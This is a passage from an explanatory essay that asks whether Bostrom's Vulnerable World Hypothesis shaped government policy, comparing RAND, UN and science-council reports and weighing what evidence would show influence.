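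Willis and colleagues also differ from Bostrom on how to deal with ignorance. They advise governments to plan when there is adequate evidence about a risk, fund research that reduces uncertainty, and adapt their strategies where uncertainty will remain. Bostrom thinks it might be necessary to build expensive new powers before anyone knows which technology will require them. Under RAND's approach, a black ball that nobody could yet describe might justify a research budget, but it would be hard to justify monitoring everyone.

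Bostrom and the RAND team both thank Jason Matheny, who became RAND's president in 2022. Bostrom also thanks Helen Toner, the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby, and Ben Buchanan, who later advised the White House on AI. People close to government therefore knew the argument early. They may not have agreed with it, since authors often thank the readers who objected most. Toner, for one, came to prefer a less controlling policy and later argued for adapting to AI misuse.

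*Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a 2023 study from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), sounds closer to the hypothesis. Its summary warns of growing evidence that an existential risk is "increasingly likely and driven by technological development". It adds that the risks of new technologies were often small compared with their benefits but no longer are. These claims are more definite than Bostrom's, since he leaves open whether his hypothesis is true.

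The summary does not name him, however, and it places the problem within the Sendai Framework, a 2015 UN agreement on reducing disaster risk. A government that accepted this view could work through its existing disaster agencies without having to conclude that the world needs near-perfect policing or a new authority above states.

Even the word "vulnerability" in such documents is poor evidence of Bostrom's influence, because disaster researchers were using it in their own sense long before he wrote. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential governing the drivers of global and existential catastrophes* (2023) started from a list of 302 hazards and identified ten that could escalate worldwide. It holds that a hazard leads to catastrophe when it meets a corresponding vulnerability and exposure. For disaster researchers, a vulnerability is a weakness in the people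 or systems that a hazard strikes, such as a hospital without a backup generator, whereas Bostrom applies the word to a level of technology.

### What would prove influence?

To show that the paper influenced a policy, one would need evidence that officials encountered its argument, used it in their decision, and would have decided differently without it. A recommendation that cited the paper as a reason would be good evidence for the first two points. Drafting records would be better, especially if they showed officials adding or strengthening a proposal after reading the paper. A statement by the person who wrote the policy would also help, though people can misremember where they got an idea.

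A policy's resemblance to the ideas in Bostrom's paper is much weaker evidence of influence, especially if the policy is common. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the paper influenced a certain committee, which then recommends background checks for laboratory staff. If 95 percent of influenced committees would recommend these checks, but so would 90 percent of other committees, the recommendation raises the chance of influence only to 10.5 percent.

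The committee might instead recommend a worldwide surveillance network in case somebody invents a weapon of mass destruction that is easy to make. If 10 percent of committees influenced by the argument would recommend this, and only 1 percent of other committees would, the chance that the argument influenced this one rises to about 53 percent. These probabilities are invented. The policies that governments have actually adopted or proposed, such as screening DNA orders, are much more like the laboratory checks than the surveillance network, and biosecurity specialists had recommended them for their own reasons.

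A missing citation doesn't rule out influence. An official may pick up an idea at a workshop and forget its source, or leave out the urn image because it would look odd in a briefing for ministers. In such cases, only the people involved or their notes could show whether the argument influenced them.

### Has any government used it to justify surveillance?

There is no well-known case of a government citing the hypothesis to justify closer surveillance of its citizens. Hobson and Corry's fear that it could lead to planetary surveillance is so far a warning about the future. Governments that want more surveillance can already appeal to terrorism, crime or espionage, which are much easier to explain to voters than a technology that has not been invented. A state might use the argument in secret planning, which would not appear in the public record.

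Xiaohu Zhu, of an organization called University AI, translated the working paper into Chinese, and Bostrom's website hosts the translation. In his abstract, Bostrom explains what a general ability to stabilize a vulnerable world would require. In a foreword, Zhu drops the condition that the world be vulnerable and writes that "we need to improve" preventive policing and global governance. The foreword is one translator's summary and is not evidence of the Chinese government's views.

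Zhu translates "vulnerable" in the title as *ruòshì*, a word that Chinese speakers often use for disadvantaged social groups. Another translator might well choose *cuìruò*, meaning fragile, so a search of Chinese official documents for Zhu's title would miss any that used *cuìruò* instead.
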